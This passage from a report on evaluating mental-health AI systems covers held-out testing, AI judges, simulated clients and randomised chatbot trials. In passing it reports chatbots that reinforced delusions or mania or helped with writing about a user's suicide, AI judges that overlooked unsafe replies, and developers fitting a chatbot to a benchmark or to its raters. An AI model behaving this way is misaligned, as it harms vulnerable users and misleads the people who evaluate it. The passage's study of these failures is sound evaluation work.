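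Forecasting a client's score after treatment is harder, but a model can still do it well without predicting improvement. Suppose starting scores on a depression questionnaire have a standard deviation of 5, improvement has a standard deviation of 3, and the two are unrelated. A model that just repeats each client's starting score will have a correlation of 5/√(5² + 3²), or about 0.86, with the final score and zero with improvement. It would pass a held-out test at any clinic with this pattern of scores, but it wouldn't help decide whom to treat.

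Real models show a milder version of this. *Can we improve prediction of psychotherapy outcomes through pretraining with simulated data?* (Jacobs, Voelkle and colleagues, 2026) used records from 463 patients who had CBT for obsessive-compulsive disorder in Berlin. Its random forest had some success in predicting who would finish below a fixed score, but almost none in predicting who would improve by more than measurement error. It identified 92% of the patients who improved this much but only 13% of those who did not, because it predicted improvement for nearly everyone. Coutts et al. and Kravchenko et al. also found that a patient's final state was easier to predict than the change.

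| Study and measure of performance | Final state | Change during treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Coutts and colleagues, correlation in the other study's patients | 0.40 and 0.58 | 0.20 and 0.14 |
| Kravchenko and colleagues, AUC in later patients | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Jacobs and colleagues, balanced accuracy in held-out patients | 0.65 | 0.53 |

Other published figures for psychotherapy look better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Treatment Response in Patients With Anxiety Disorders*, combined studies that predicted who would respond to CBT and found a pooled accuracy of 0.74. But those results came from internal validation, and a new study's accuracy would be expected to fall anywhere from 0.39 to 0.97. The highest accuracy, about 0.9, came from a study published in 2015, and the lowest, about 0.5, from one published in 2024. Several of the early studies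 had fewer than 50 patients. Small samples produce more extreme results, and the best of these are the most likely to attract attention.

Even a perfect forecast of improvement would not identify who benefits from treatment, because some people would have improved without it. In the 18 trials that Hieronymus and colleagues used, among patients who still had a score at four weeks, 36.4% of those who took a drug and 31.1% of those who took a placebo were in remission. If the drugs never prevented a remission, only about one in seven remissions in the drug group was due to the drug. This estimate is rough because more people dropped out of the placebo group. A model that predicts remission is therefore mostly predicting who would recover without the drug.

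Kravchenko and colleagues point out that a patient whom their models predict will do badly in online therapy might do just as badly in person.

To predict who benefits, a model has to estimate the difference that treatment makes to each client, Y(1) − Y(0), which no held-out set can contain. Evaluators can only check these estimates in groups, using people from a randomised trial. They might sort held-out participants into groups by predicted benefit, then compare treated and untreated people within each group. If the model works, treatment should make the largest average difference in the group with the highest predictions. This takes many more participants than testing a forecast of severity.

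### Using the same test too often

A held-out set gives an unbiased estimate of a system's performance the first time developers use it. If they test many versions on it and keep whichever scores highest, that score will tend to overstate how well the system performs on new cases.

Suppose developers test 20 equally good systems, each on its own group of 100 clients. The average results will differ by chance. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, each group's average has a standard error of 1/√100, or 0.1. If these averages are normally distributed, the highest of the 20 will be, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the true mean. The top-scoring system will therefore look about 0.19 standard deviations better than it is.

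On the PHQ-9, with a standard deviation of 5, that lead is nearly a whole point, and it is larger than the 0.15 standard deviations that therapists' clients gained on average from progress feedback. With 400 clients per system, the lead due to chance would shrink to 0.09 standard deviations. If the developers tested the winner on 100 new clients, its expected lead would be zero.

In the Stockholm study, random forest had the highest AUC on the later patients (0.749), although it had the lowest of all the full models in cross-validation (0.690). Its lead on the later patients was probably luck, and so a poor reason to recommend it. The difference hardly matters there, because the other full models scored between 0.732 and 0.747. Jacobs and colleagues caution that their own result may be inflated by the same problem, because they compared several versions of their method and picked the one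 that performed best on the test data.

Repeated testing does more harm when each result guides the next attempt. Developers keep a change if the held-out score rises and drop it if the score falls, and after hundreds of rounds they have fitted the system to the held-out set without training on it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *The reusable holdout* using simulated data with random labels, so no method could truly exceed 50% accuracy. An analyst who used the held-out set to help choose 500 of 10,000 variables measured over 63% accuracy on that set.

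One way to reuse held-out data without overfitting to it is to put a program between the analyst and the data. When the analyst submits a model, the program compares its performance on the training data and on the held-out data. If the two are close, the program reports only the training result, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out result with some random noise added. The program can give only a fixed number of these noisy results before the analyst needs new data.

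This lets analysts ask many more questions of one held-out set, but it works best when the set is large. With 100 clients, an accuracy figure has a standard error of up to five percentage points. A threshold wide enough to allow for that much chance variation would also leave a good deal of overfitting undetected. Most therapy studies are closer to this size than to the simulation's 10,000 data points.

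A locked test set is simpler. Someone other than the developers keeps the data and runs the finished system on it once, much as an outside contractor controlled the software in the IDx-DR trial. The developers must say in advance which version to test and which result will count. If they revise the system after seeing the result, the set is no longer unseen data for the next version.

The most convincing test is to try a system on new clients, because nobody could have fitted it to people who had not yet arrived. In *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* (2025), Bjurner, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues describe their plan for testing a model that warns therapists when a patient in online CBT is likely to do badly. They had trained the model on more than 6,000 past patients. The trial enrolled 401 new patients, and only some of their therapists received the warnings.

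To check the model's accuracy, the researchers planned to use only patients whose therapists did not get warnings. If a therapist responds to a warning by giving extra help and the patient recovers, the prediction will look wrong even though it was right when the model made it. A prediction tool's measured accuracy can therefore fall once it is in use, because its warnings help prevent the outcomes it predicts.

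### Held-out tests for systems that converse

A retinal photograph stays the same whichever system reads it, but a conversation depends on what the system says. In a held-out transcript, Colin might answer a question about his wife. If the new system asks about his sleep instead, his recorded answer no longer fits. Developers can use held-out transcripts to test a system's next reply, but not to find out how a whole conversation would go. For that they need new clients or simulated clients, which are language models that play people seeking help.

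Developers train language models on text from the internet, which may include published test questions and good answers to them. A chatbot could then reproduce an excellent reply to a well-known test message about suicide and still respond badly when a client expresses the same thought differently. Removing the exact wording from the training data doesn't fully solve this, because paraphrases and translations remain. Developers can also fit a chatbot to a test without further training, by reading the questions and adjusting the chatbot's instructions.

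Evaluators can look for leaks by writing new questions to the same specification and keeping them private. If a chatbot gives acceptable replies to 90% of the published questions and 75% of the new ones, the published ones may have been in its training data, or the new ones may be harder. Evaluators can check the difficulty by giving both sets to clinicians, or to a model whose training ended before the test was published. If either does equally well on both sets, a leak is the more likely explanation.

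A random split of conversations will put break-ups, insomnia and trouble at work in both the training and test sets, so the system is tested on new questions about familiar problems, which is still fairly easy. To test how well it handles a problem its developers did not prepare it for, evaluators have to hold out every conversation about that problem. They could hold out bereavement, for example, and then repeat the test with other problems, because any one problem may happen to resemble something in the training data. A general-purpose language model will already have been trained on text about bereavement, so this tests only what the developers added for therapy.

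Evaluators need to hold out raters as well. If the same five clinicians judge every version of a chatbot, developers may end up with one that suits those clinicians' shared preferences, such as a liking for short replies that end with a question. Evaluators can detect this by asking clinicians who took no part in development to rate the new version and an older one. If the original five prefer the new version by a wide margin and the new raters see little difference, most of the apparent improvement came from fitting the chatbot to the original raters.

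A good result also applies only to the version evaluators tested. A company can replace the language model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name, and the new model may handle some conversations worse. Small declines are hard to detect. If the share of conversations with acceptable replies fell from 90% to 85%, evaluators would need about 680 separate conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

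It makes sense to retest with a mixture of old and new questions. The old ones allow direct comparison between versions, but they become less trustworthy as developers get to know them. If scores keep rising on the old questions but stay flat on new ones of similar difficulty, the developers are improving the test result more than the chatbot.

### Generalising on the wrong outcome

All these tests change the people, the questions or the raters but keep the same outcome, so they can't show that the outcome was a poor choice. The American algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for need could have predicted costs accurately at many new hospitals. Each successful test would have made its developers more confident in it, even though it was overlooking people who needed help.

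A system can predict questionnaire scores equally well at every clinic that tries it and still fail to predict what clients want. Suppose its predictions have a correlation of 0.60 with clients' scores at every clinic, and the scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how well clients are doing by their own standards. The correlation between the predictions and how well clients are doing by their own standards could then be anywhere from −0.39 to 0.99, so multiplying the two figures to get 0.30 doesn't give a reliable estimate. The system may be predicting the part of the score that reflects what clients care about, or mostly the part that doesn't.

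Adding more clinics would make the 0.60 estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow that range. To narrow it, evaluators have to measure the other outcome in at least some of the held-out clients.

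## Ratings of therapy conversations by experts and AI judges

Evaluators can score what a system says to clients instead of waiting to find out how the clients fare. This is much faster, and clients don't have to fill in a second questionnaire, but it replaces the client's outcome with a rater's opinion of the conversation. The scores are therefore useful only if raters agree with each other and prefer the conversations that help clients.

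### How experts score a human therapist

Psychologists have scored human therapists this way for decades. Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021) contains a scale and manual that Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck wrote in 1980 for cognitive therapy, an early form of CBT. A rater watches, listens to or reads a session and scores 11 skills from 0 (poor) to 6 (excellent), for a total out of 66. Six of the skills, such as understanding the patient and using the time well, would matter in most kinds of therapy. The other five, such as choosing a promising strategy for change and setting useful homework, are more specific to CBT.

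Young and Beck describe what a therapist has to do to earn each even-numbered score. One of the skills is guided discovery, which means helping patients work things out for themselves. A therapist who lectures or cross-examines the patient gets 0. One who relies too heavily on persuasion, but is supportive enough that the patient doesn't feel attacked, gets 2. A therapist who mostly helps the patient weigh evidence and alternatives gets 4, and one who is especially good at this gets 6. A chatbot that argued Colin into leaving his wife would score badly on guided discovery even if leaving turned out to be the right decision.

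For strategy and technique, Young and Beck tell raters to ignore whether the patient changed, so a therapist could score 66 for a session that did the patient no good. This is fair to therapists, who can do everything well and still fail with a very difficult problem. But nobody can treat the score as a measure of patient outcomes without separate evidence that the two are connected.

Trained raters often disagree about the scores. Roth, Myles-Hooton and Branson (2019), in *Judging clinical competence using structured observation tools*, asked six experienced psychologists to rate 25 videos of trainee therapists on a revised version of the scale. The psychologists' agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between sessions rather than from the raters.

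Earlier studies had reported ICCs from 0.40 to 0.98, with a median of 0.65. ICCs tend to be highest when raters work together and discuss their differences. In one study that Roth and colleagues describe, the ICC was 0.94 for raters within the research team but fell to 0.47 when the researchers added an outside expert. A high ICC may therefore mean only that a team has settled on its own way of scoring.

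In 2022 the Beck Institute reported that 45 trained clinicians had rated the same session and given nearly 45 different scores. If these were total scores, which are whole numbers from 0 to 66, the highest and lowest must have been dozens of points apart. The institute has since revised the scale to describe the required behaviour more precisely.

Some disagreements between raters are hard to settle with better descriptions. In Roth's study, therapists sometimes set up an exercise skilfully but aimed it at something that wasn't central to the client's problem. Some raters gave a high score for the skill, and others gave a low score for the misjudged topic. Training could get them all to score such cases the same way, but it wouldn't show which score was right.

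Averaging the scores of several raters reduces the random part of their disagreement. If single raters have an ICC of 0.42, the average of k raters has an ICC of 0.42k / (1 + 0.42(k − 1)), which is 0.59 for two raters and 0.81 for six. But six raters per session would be very expensive. Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, note that reviewing a session often takes longer than the session itself.

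### A modern benchmark, step by step

Chatbot developers want to score thousands of replies every time they change a model. They mostly use AI judges, which are language models that score another system's output. Developers give these judges a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a large recent example. According to a machine-written news brief, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), it contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, ranging from ordinary concerns to emergencies. The people in them include teenagers, adults and carers. More than 80 licensed clinicians from 22 countries helped build the benchmark, which has 5,262 criteria, each weighted by importance.

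In a test of this kind, the system reads a conversation and writes the next reply. An AI judge then decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and a program adds up the weights. Suppose Colin has written that he and his wife had another row and that he is thinking of leaving tonight. A clinician might write these criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the reply do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks what happened and whether everyone is safe | 5 | Yes |
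| Helps him separate tonight's plans from the decision about his marriage | 4 | No |
| Suggests something he could do tomorrow | 3 | Yes |
| Tells him whether to leave his wife | −6 | No |

The reply earns 8 of a possible 12 points, or 67%. If it had also told him to leave, it would have earned 2 points, or 17%. The score therefore depends heavily on the weights, which are a matter of judgment. A clinician who thought direct advice was a minor fault might have set the penalty at −2, and the reply that told him to leave would then have earned 50%.

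These invented criteria apply to one conversation, and most of MentalHealthBench's probably do too. OpenAI criticises earlier evaluations for using broad, predefined criteria. MentalHealthBench also has 5,262 criteria, just over four for every conversation, and would need far fewer if it applied the same few throughout. OpenAI had already used conversation-specific criteria in HealthBench, its earlier, more general health benchmark. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), each of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations had a custom rubric written by physicians.

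This partly solves the problem of individual needs. A general rubric might reward every reply that recommends couples therapy, whereas a clinician who has read that Colin already tried it can write a criterion against suggesting it again. But the clinician still has to guess from a few messages what Colin wants. Two people could write the same messages, one hoping for a push towards a decision and the other only wanting somebody to listen, and the benchmark would give a reply the same score for both. In the school counselling trial, an assessor could ask the pupils about their goals, but a synthetic conversation has no real client to ask.

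Other developers involve clients in choosing the criteria. The ten-person panel behind *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk conversations, included people who had received support from human therapists and from AI. The panel decided that a system should be able to hold a therapeutically competent conversation as well as detect a crisis. Former clients may well notice things that clinicians miss, but like clinicians, they can't know what Colin wants.

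Benchmarks can also stop distinguishing between the best systems. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) compared 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health, using three AI judges from different companies. The leading models were statistically tied. They may be equally good, or the criteria may miss the differences between them.

### How often clinicians and AI judges agree

Developers use AI judges in place of clinicians, so they need to know how closely the two agree. One of the most detailed checks concerns VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which covers five aspects of safety, including whether the chatbot notices the risk and whether it guides the person to human help.

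In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations. They graded each aspect from "best practice" down to "high potential for harm", with a middle grade for replies that fell short but were unlikely to hurt anyone, or marked it as not applying to the conversation. Agreement between clinicians was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Agreement between the main AI judge, GPT-4o, and the clinicians' consensus was 0.81.

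This doesn't mean that the judge was more dependable than a clinician. The consensus was usually the rating that at least two of the three clinicians had chosen, which removes some individual quirks and makes it easier to match than one clinician's ratings. When Bentley added the judge as another rater alongside the clinicians, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as without it.

Clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm" in 106 cases, and the four AI judges that Bentley tested missed 15% to 23% of them, which is more worrying than the overall figure suggests. The clinicians disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time, most often with one choosing "best practice" and another "high potential for harm". All six worked for Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH, and had trained on the rubric. Outside clinicians might well agree less, as Roth's examples suggest.

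Newer chatbots may also be harder for AI judges to rate. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o but 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The other three judges showed a similar pattern, so GPT-4o rating its own replies differently may not explain the gap. Clinicians were also most consistent when rating GPT-4o, and in practice ratings, longer and more complicated replies had seemed harder to agree on. Developers should therefore validate a judge again before using it to rate newer chatbots.

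As with psychiatric diagnoses, the percentage of cases in which two raters agree can be misleading without kappa. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, uses an AI judge to score how chatbots affect people's wellbeing, learning and relationships. The majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.667. *MHSafeEval* (2026) tests whether AI counsellors cause harm. There, a judge agreed with one expert more often, in 86.8% of cases, but kappa was only 0.327.

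Kappa is lower in the second study because most of its cases were harmful. If a judge and an expert both labeled nearly every case "harmful", they would agree about 80% of the time by chance, compared with 50% in ImpactBench. So the judge could have reached most of the 86.8% agreement without reading the conversations.

When AI judges disagree with experts, they are usually too generous. For *CounselBench*, 100 mental health professionals completed 2,000 evaluations of answers to questions from a public counselling forum. AI judges consistently rated AI models' answers higher than the professionals did and overlooked safety concerns the professionals raised. Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges rated 50 medical answers, and all four were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, so their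 average rating would also have been too lenient.

The largest comparison is MentalAlign-70k, from *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,000 messages from people seeking support, each with one human reply and nine AI replies. Three experts and four AI judges rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven attributes. Badawi and colleagues calculated two kinds of intraclass correlation (ICC), consistency, which is high if judges and experts put the systems in the same order, and absolute agreement, which also requires similar scores.

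| Attribute | Experts' average score | Consistency | Absolute agreement | How far judges' averages exceeded experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3.7 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.48–0.84 | 0.25–0.77 |
| Empathy | 4.0 | 0.84–0.91 | 0.29–0.50 | 0.58–0.82 |
| Safety | 4.7 | 0.26–0.69 | 0.12–0.60 | 0.12–0.25 |

For empathy, the AI judges ranked the systems in roughly the same order as the experts but scored them far too high. This matters little if a developer only wants to know which system is more empathetic. But if the developer requires an average of 4.5 before releasing a chatbot, the experts' average of 4.0 would fail, while all four judges' averages would pass.

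The ICCs also make the judges look more reliable than they are, because Badawi and colleagues calculated them after averaging each system's ratings over all 1,000 conversations, which removed most of the noise. On individual replies, the judges' empathy ratings typically differed from the experts' by about 1.1 points on the five-point scale. A judge could therefore rank chatbots well and still be unreliable about whether a particular reply to Colin was empathetic.

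### Why concrete failures are easier to agree on

Raters agree most easily on questions they can answer by pointing to specific words, such as whether a chatbot gave the number of a crisis line. Young and Beck name understanding as one of the hardest skills to agree on. To score it, a rater has to grasp what they call the patient's "internal reality" and decide whether the therapist grasped it too. Strategy is also difficult, because raters have to predict whether a plan would work for this client.

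Clinicians also share more rules about danger than about warmth. Bentley's rubric draws on clinical guidelines for suicide prevention, so raters don't have to rely only on their own taste. No comparable guideline exists for how warm a reply to Colin should be, and the right amount of warmth may be different for Marta.

The design of VERA-MH takes advantage of this. Belli and colleagues divided the rubric into up to 35 narrow questions, most with a yes-or-no answer. The judge starts with the most serious failures in each aspect of safety, and the first failure it finds determines the rating. Belli and colleagues found that this made clinicians agree more with each other and with the AI judge. Developers can also see exactly what went wrong.

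Judges do much worse when they have to give an overall impression of safety. In MentalAlign-70k, safety had some of the lowest consistency of the seven attributes, which seems to contradict the idea that safety is easy to rate. Consistency was low partly because almost every system scored well. The experts' average safety scores ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance. When scores are that close, small errors can change how the systems rank. On individual replies, judges were closer to the experts on safety than on empathy, with a typical difference of about 0.7 points.

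But the missed dangers in CounselBench show that the narrow range isn't the whole explanation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) concludes that AI judges may be better at detecting clear, surface-level safety signals than at evaluating anything that depends on context. So it's reasonable to ask an AI judge whether the chatbot described a suicide method, but risky to rely on it to decide whether the reply was safe.

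Narrow questions seem to help with rating therapeutic skill as well. Pillai and colleagues used a 60-item scale for therapy with people who have psychosis, and a therapist either satisfies each item or doesn't. Two supervisors who rated the same ten sessions agreed with a kappa of 0.71. This suggests that the form of the question matters as much as the topic, although the kappa is not directly comparable with the ICC of 0.42 in Roth's study. The best of three fairly small AI models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72 against the supervisors' ratings, so it still made many errors.

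This reliability can come with lower validity. "Did the therapist set an agenda?" is easy to answer, but the agenda may have left out what the client most needed to talk about. Even within VERA-MH, clinicians disagreed about 34% of the ratings for guiding people to human care. Some of those ratings require a clinician to judge whether the advice was well targeted or overwhelming, and a simple yes-or-no question can't replace that judgment.

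### Testing with simulated clients

Simulated clients let evaluators test a chatbot over a whole conversation with someone in crisis, without exposing anyone to harm.

On 31 August 2026, the AI research organisation Transluce published an evaluation that used 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases. These users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 variants of AI models released since May 2024, an average of about four conversations for each pairing of user and variant. AI judges then scored 14 kinds of behaviour, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest were more exploratory.

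Newer models did much better in obvious crises. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, compared with roughly 2% to 36% for the newest models. Newer models almost never encouraged suicide, but they still sometimes treated a dangerous situation as a practical task, for example by helping with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide.

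Transluce also checked whether evaluators' tests reflect the apps that ordinary people use. Most evaluators send messages directly to a model through a developer interface (API), whereas an app may add hidden instructions, safety filters or a banner with crisis numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Apart from the banners, models were not generally safer in the apps.

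That makes API tests of current models more credible. It doesn't show how older models behaved in the apps, because people can no longer use those models there and the apps may have had different safeguards at the time. API tests also don't cover anything that happens outside the text. VERA-MH, for example, doesn't assess pop-ups or any system that passes a conversation to a human.

Simulated clients have a great advantage over real ones because they can start every conversation in the same state. The simulated Colin can talk to two chatbots, or two versions of one chatbot, without remembering the first conversation. If one chatbot handles him worse, the evaluator knows that a change in his state beforehand wasn't the reason. Repeated runs will still vary by chance, but the evaluator can run as many as the budget allows.

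The quality of the results depends on how closely the simulated clients resemble real ones. Early versions of VERA-MH's simulated clients wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, which few people in distress would do. Belli and colleagues changed the instructions so that clients wrote as their character would and could leave if the chatbot wasn't helping. Many of the new clients ended the conversation in apparent frustration.

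In Bentley's study, clinicians rated an earlier set of simulated clients for realism from 1 to 5. The average was 3.4 for how the clients presented their problems and 2.9 for how they communicated. The clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the level in the client's instructions 72% of the time. Their ratings of how openly the client disclosed that risk matched only 37% of the time, although most of the mismatches were by one category. The low match on disclosure is a serious weakness, because suicidal thoughts are hardest for a chatbot to recognise when people only hint at them. If a simulated client is supposed to hint but says it outright, the test is easier than the chatbot's developers intended.

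Transluce used human labelling and automated checks, and improved its simulated users with anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about their mental health. This information is better evidence than a clinician's impression, since clinicians mostly know how people talk to them rather than to chatbots. But a simulated user can word things as real users do and still react differently when a chatbot says something hurtful.

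Failure rates in simulation also don't measure how often real conversations go wrong. Transluce chose many of its simulated users because they were difficult. In Sword Health's *MindEval*, another benchmark in which a simulated patient talks to a chatbot, the mix of patients also reflects the developers' choices rather than the population. A fall from 70% to 10% on such a test is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't mean that 10% of real users in crisis are getting harmful replies.

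A simulated client can't show whether anyone got better, however realistic it is. An evaluator could ask the simulated Marta to fill in the PHQ-9 before and after eight sessions, and her score might fall from 16 to 9, but no real person would have slept any better. The language model would be predicting what a client would say after eight sessions, and it may have learned from its training text that clients in therapy usually improve.

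### Does rated skill predict improvement?

Ratings would still be useful evidence of benefit if clients did better when raters thought the therapy was good. Researchers have studied this in human therapists for years, usually separating adherence (whether the therapist used the therapy's methods) from competence (how skilfully they used them).

*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and Simmonds-Buckley, 2022) combined 62 studies and found no significant association between adherence and outcome. Competence had a correlation of 0.17 with outcome (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.26) in studies that treated every client as independent, but no significant correlation in studies that allowed for several clients sharing a therapist. Integrity, which covers adherence and competence together, had a correlation of 0.15 in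 the first kind of study and 0.23 in the second, though the second figure was very uncertain (0.01 to 0.43). In routine care, Bergvall and colleagues (2024) found no association between competence and outcome.

A correlation of 0.17 means competence accounts for about 3% of the variation in client outcomes. Pillai and colleagues describe adherence as one of the strongest predictors of good outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with Power and colleagues' results. The difference matters for AI because some researchers already use AI ratings of CBT skill as a reward for training therapy models, according to Pillai and colleagues.

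People who defend these ratings can reply that the studies were bound to underestimate the link. Noisy ratings are one reason, and the size of their effect is easy to estimate:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcome)

If the ratings have a reliability of 0.42, as in Roth's study, and the outcome measure has a reliability of 0.85, an observed correlation of 0.17 implies a true correlation of 0.28. With the median rating reliability of 0.65 from earlier studies, the true correlation would be 0.23. Measurement error therefore makes the correlation look weaker than it is, but even a correlation of 0.28 leaves more than 90% of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

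Studies of therapists also tend to cover a narrow range of skill. Clinics don't employ very unskilled therapists, such as ones who cross-examine their patients, and researchers often give therapists extra training before a trial. If nearly everyone is fairly competent, differences in competence can't explain much of the variation in client outcomes. Chatbots have ranged more widely, from systems that usually reinforced delusions to ones that rarely do. If chatbots varied twice as much in competence as the therapists in these studies, and each extra point of competence helped clients just as much, the correlation of 0.17 would rise to about 0.33. Among the best chatbots, which are much more alike, ratings again wouldn't predict well which one helps clients most.

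Therapists may also obscure the link between ratings and outcomes by adapting to their clients. Suppose a therapist prepares carefully for clients who are doing badly and prepares less for those who are recovering anyway. Her best-rated sessions will be with the clients who have the worst outcomes, even if her extra effort helps every one of them. A therapist may also abandon the manual because it isn't working, which lowers her adherence score with a client who was already unlikely to improve.

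Bias can also make competence appear to matter more than it does, because good therapy is easier to deliver to a client who turns up, does the homework and is already improving. Young and Beck tell raters to take account of how difficult the patient seems, but raters can only do this roughly. Correlations alone can't show whether competence matters more or less than it appears to.

The choice of criteria may also matter. Roth and colleagues describe a scale with four broad items, including overall competence and flexibility, and its scores were significantly associated with outcome. A rater's general impression may capture something important that a long list of specific behaviours misses. If so, the narrow questions that make AI judges reliable could also make their scores worse at predicting who improves.

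All this evidence comes from human therapists. To find out whether ratings of chatbots predict benefit, researchers would have to randomly assign real clients to a chatbot with high ratings or one with low ratings, both safe enough to use, and compare how the clients do. If the highly rated chatbot's clients did no better, developers would need different criteria, even if clinicians and AI judges had agreed closely when using the old ones.

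## Randomised trials of AI therapy systems

A randomised trial can't reveal how Marta would have slept without support, but it can estimate how much a system helps clients on average. Because chance makes the two groups alike on average at the start, the comparison group's later scores can stand in for what the treated group would have scored:

estimated average effect = mean score with the system − mean score in the comparison group

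With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 5, the estimated difference in mean scores has a standard error of 5 × √(2/100), or about 0.7 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 1.4 points either way, which is wide for a treatment that might lower scores by only one or two points.

A randomised trial estimates a treatment's average effect on the outcomes measured, relative to what the comparison group received. Trials of AI therapy have nearly always measured symptoms by questionnaire, but what the comparison group received has varied widely.

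### Three trials against a waiting list

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College. A language model writes Therabot's replies, whereas older, rule-based chatbots choose from replies that people wrote in advance. The trial assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. For four weeks the Therabot group received daily prompts to use the chatbot, and for another four they could use it as they liked.

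Among participants with depression, PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.1 points in four weeks with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average 51% reduction in depression symptoms, but that is relative to participants' own starting scores, and the waiting-list group improved about half as much without a chatbot. The 3.7-point difference between the groups at eight weeks is still large for a depression treatment.

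The waiting-list group fared very differently in a trial of Kai, another conversational system. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. A second report on what appears to be the same trial, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (2026), covers 977 students and gives the scores in more detail. Anxiety scores on the GAD-7, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, fell by 0.9 points with Kai and rose by 1.2 on the waiting list.

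More than half of the two-point gap therefore came from the waiting-list group getting worse. Kai may still have helped by keeping students from getting worse during a difficult few months, since the trial ran from April to October 2025, a period that included Israel's war with Iran. But a system that helps in this way may do less for people in calmer times.

The largest of the three trials also had the longest follow-up. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild distress and gave half of them free access to Mindsurf, an app with an AI conversational agent, a mood diary and guided exercises. The other half got access six months later. A combined measure of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being showed better mental health in the Mindsurf group, by about 0.30 standard deviations after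 one and two months and 0.25 after six. Depression scores on the PHQ-8 were about 1.5 points lower in the Mindsurf group, and 50% of that group had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the others.

Women with the app also reported missing 0.08 fewer days of work a week, a fall of 16%. This is self-reported too, but a count of missed days depends less on how someone interprets the question than a rating of low mood does. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the AI agent, because everyone who had the agent also had the exercises and the diary.

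### How the comparison group changes the answer

A waiting list is a reasonable comparison if people would otherwise get no help, but it can make a system look better than it is. People who expect help in two months may put off looking for it elsewhere, and those who hoped for the chatbot may be disappointed. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, the plan for a review of such trials, warns that researchers often compare a highly engaging chatbot with a much less engaging control, such as minimal education. A difference in outcomes may then come from attention and raised hopes.

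In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) gave 540 American adults six weeks with either Limbic Care, a generative app that teaches CBT, or a PDF workbook with the same exercises. App users spent an average of 61 minutes with their material, compared with 16 minutes for workbook users. But depression scores fell by similar amounts, 3.0 points with the app and 2.8 with the workbook, and anxiety fell slightly more with the workbook. Neither difference was significant.

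McFadyen and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the app, highlight that people who used its personalised "guided sessions" more had larger falls in anxiety. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to these sessions, so the 30% who completed one may have been more motivated or had problems that were easier to solve. When the researchers compared these users with people who had read a reasonable amount of the workbook, the difference in anxiety was no longer significant, although daily functioning improved more in the guided-session group.

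In a trial of the chatbot Woebot, the two groups' treatments differed even less. For two weeks, 160 people used either the rule-based version or a new generative one. The company mainly wanted to assess safety and user experience, and the two versions did about equally well on both. This is useful to know before a larger trial, but two weeks is too short to find out which version helps depression more.

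*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) reports a trial that assigned 147 adults to a therapy app called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention. The two chatbot groups were meant to have nine conversations over three weeks. Compared with no intervention, ChatMind lowered depression scores on the PHQ-9 by 2.7 points and ChatGPT lowered them by 2.5. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale.

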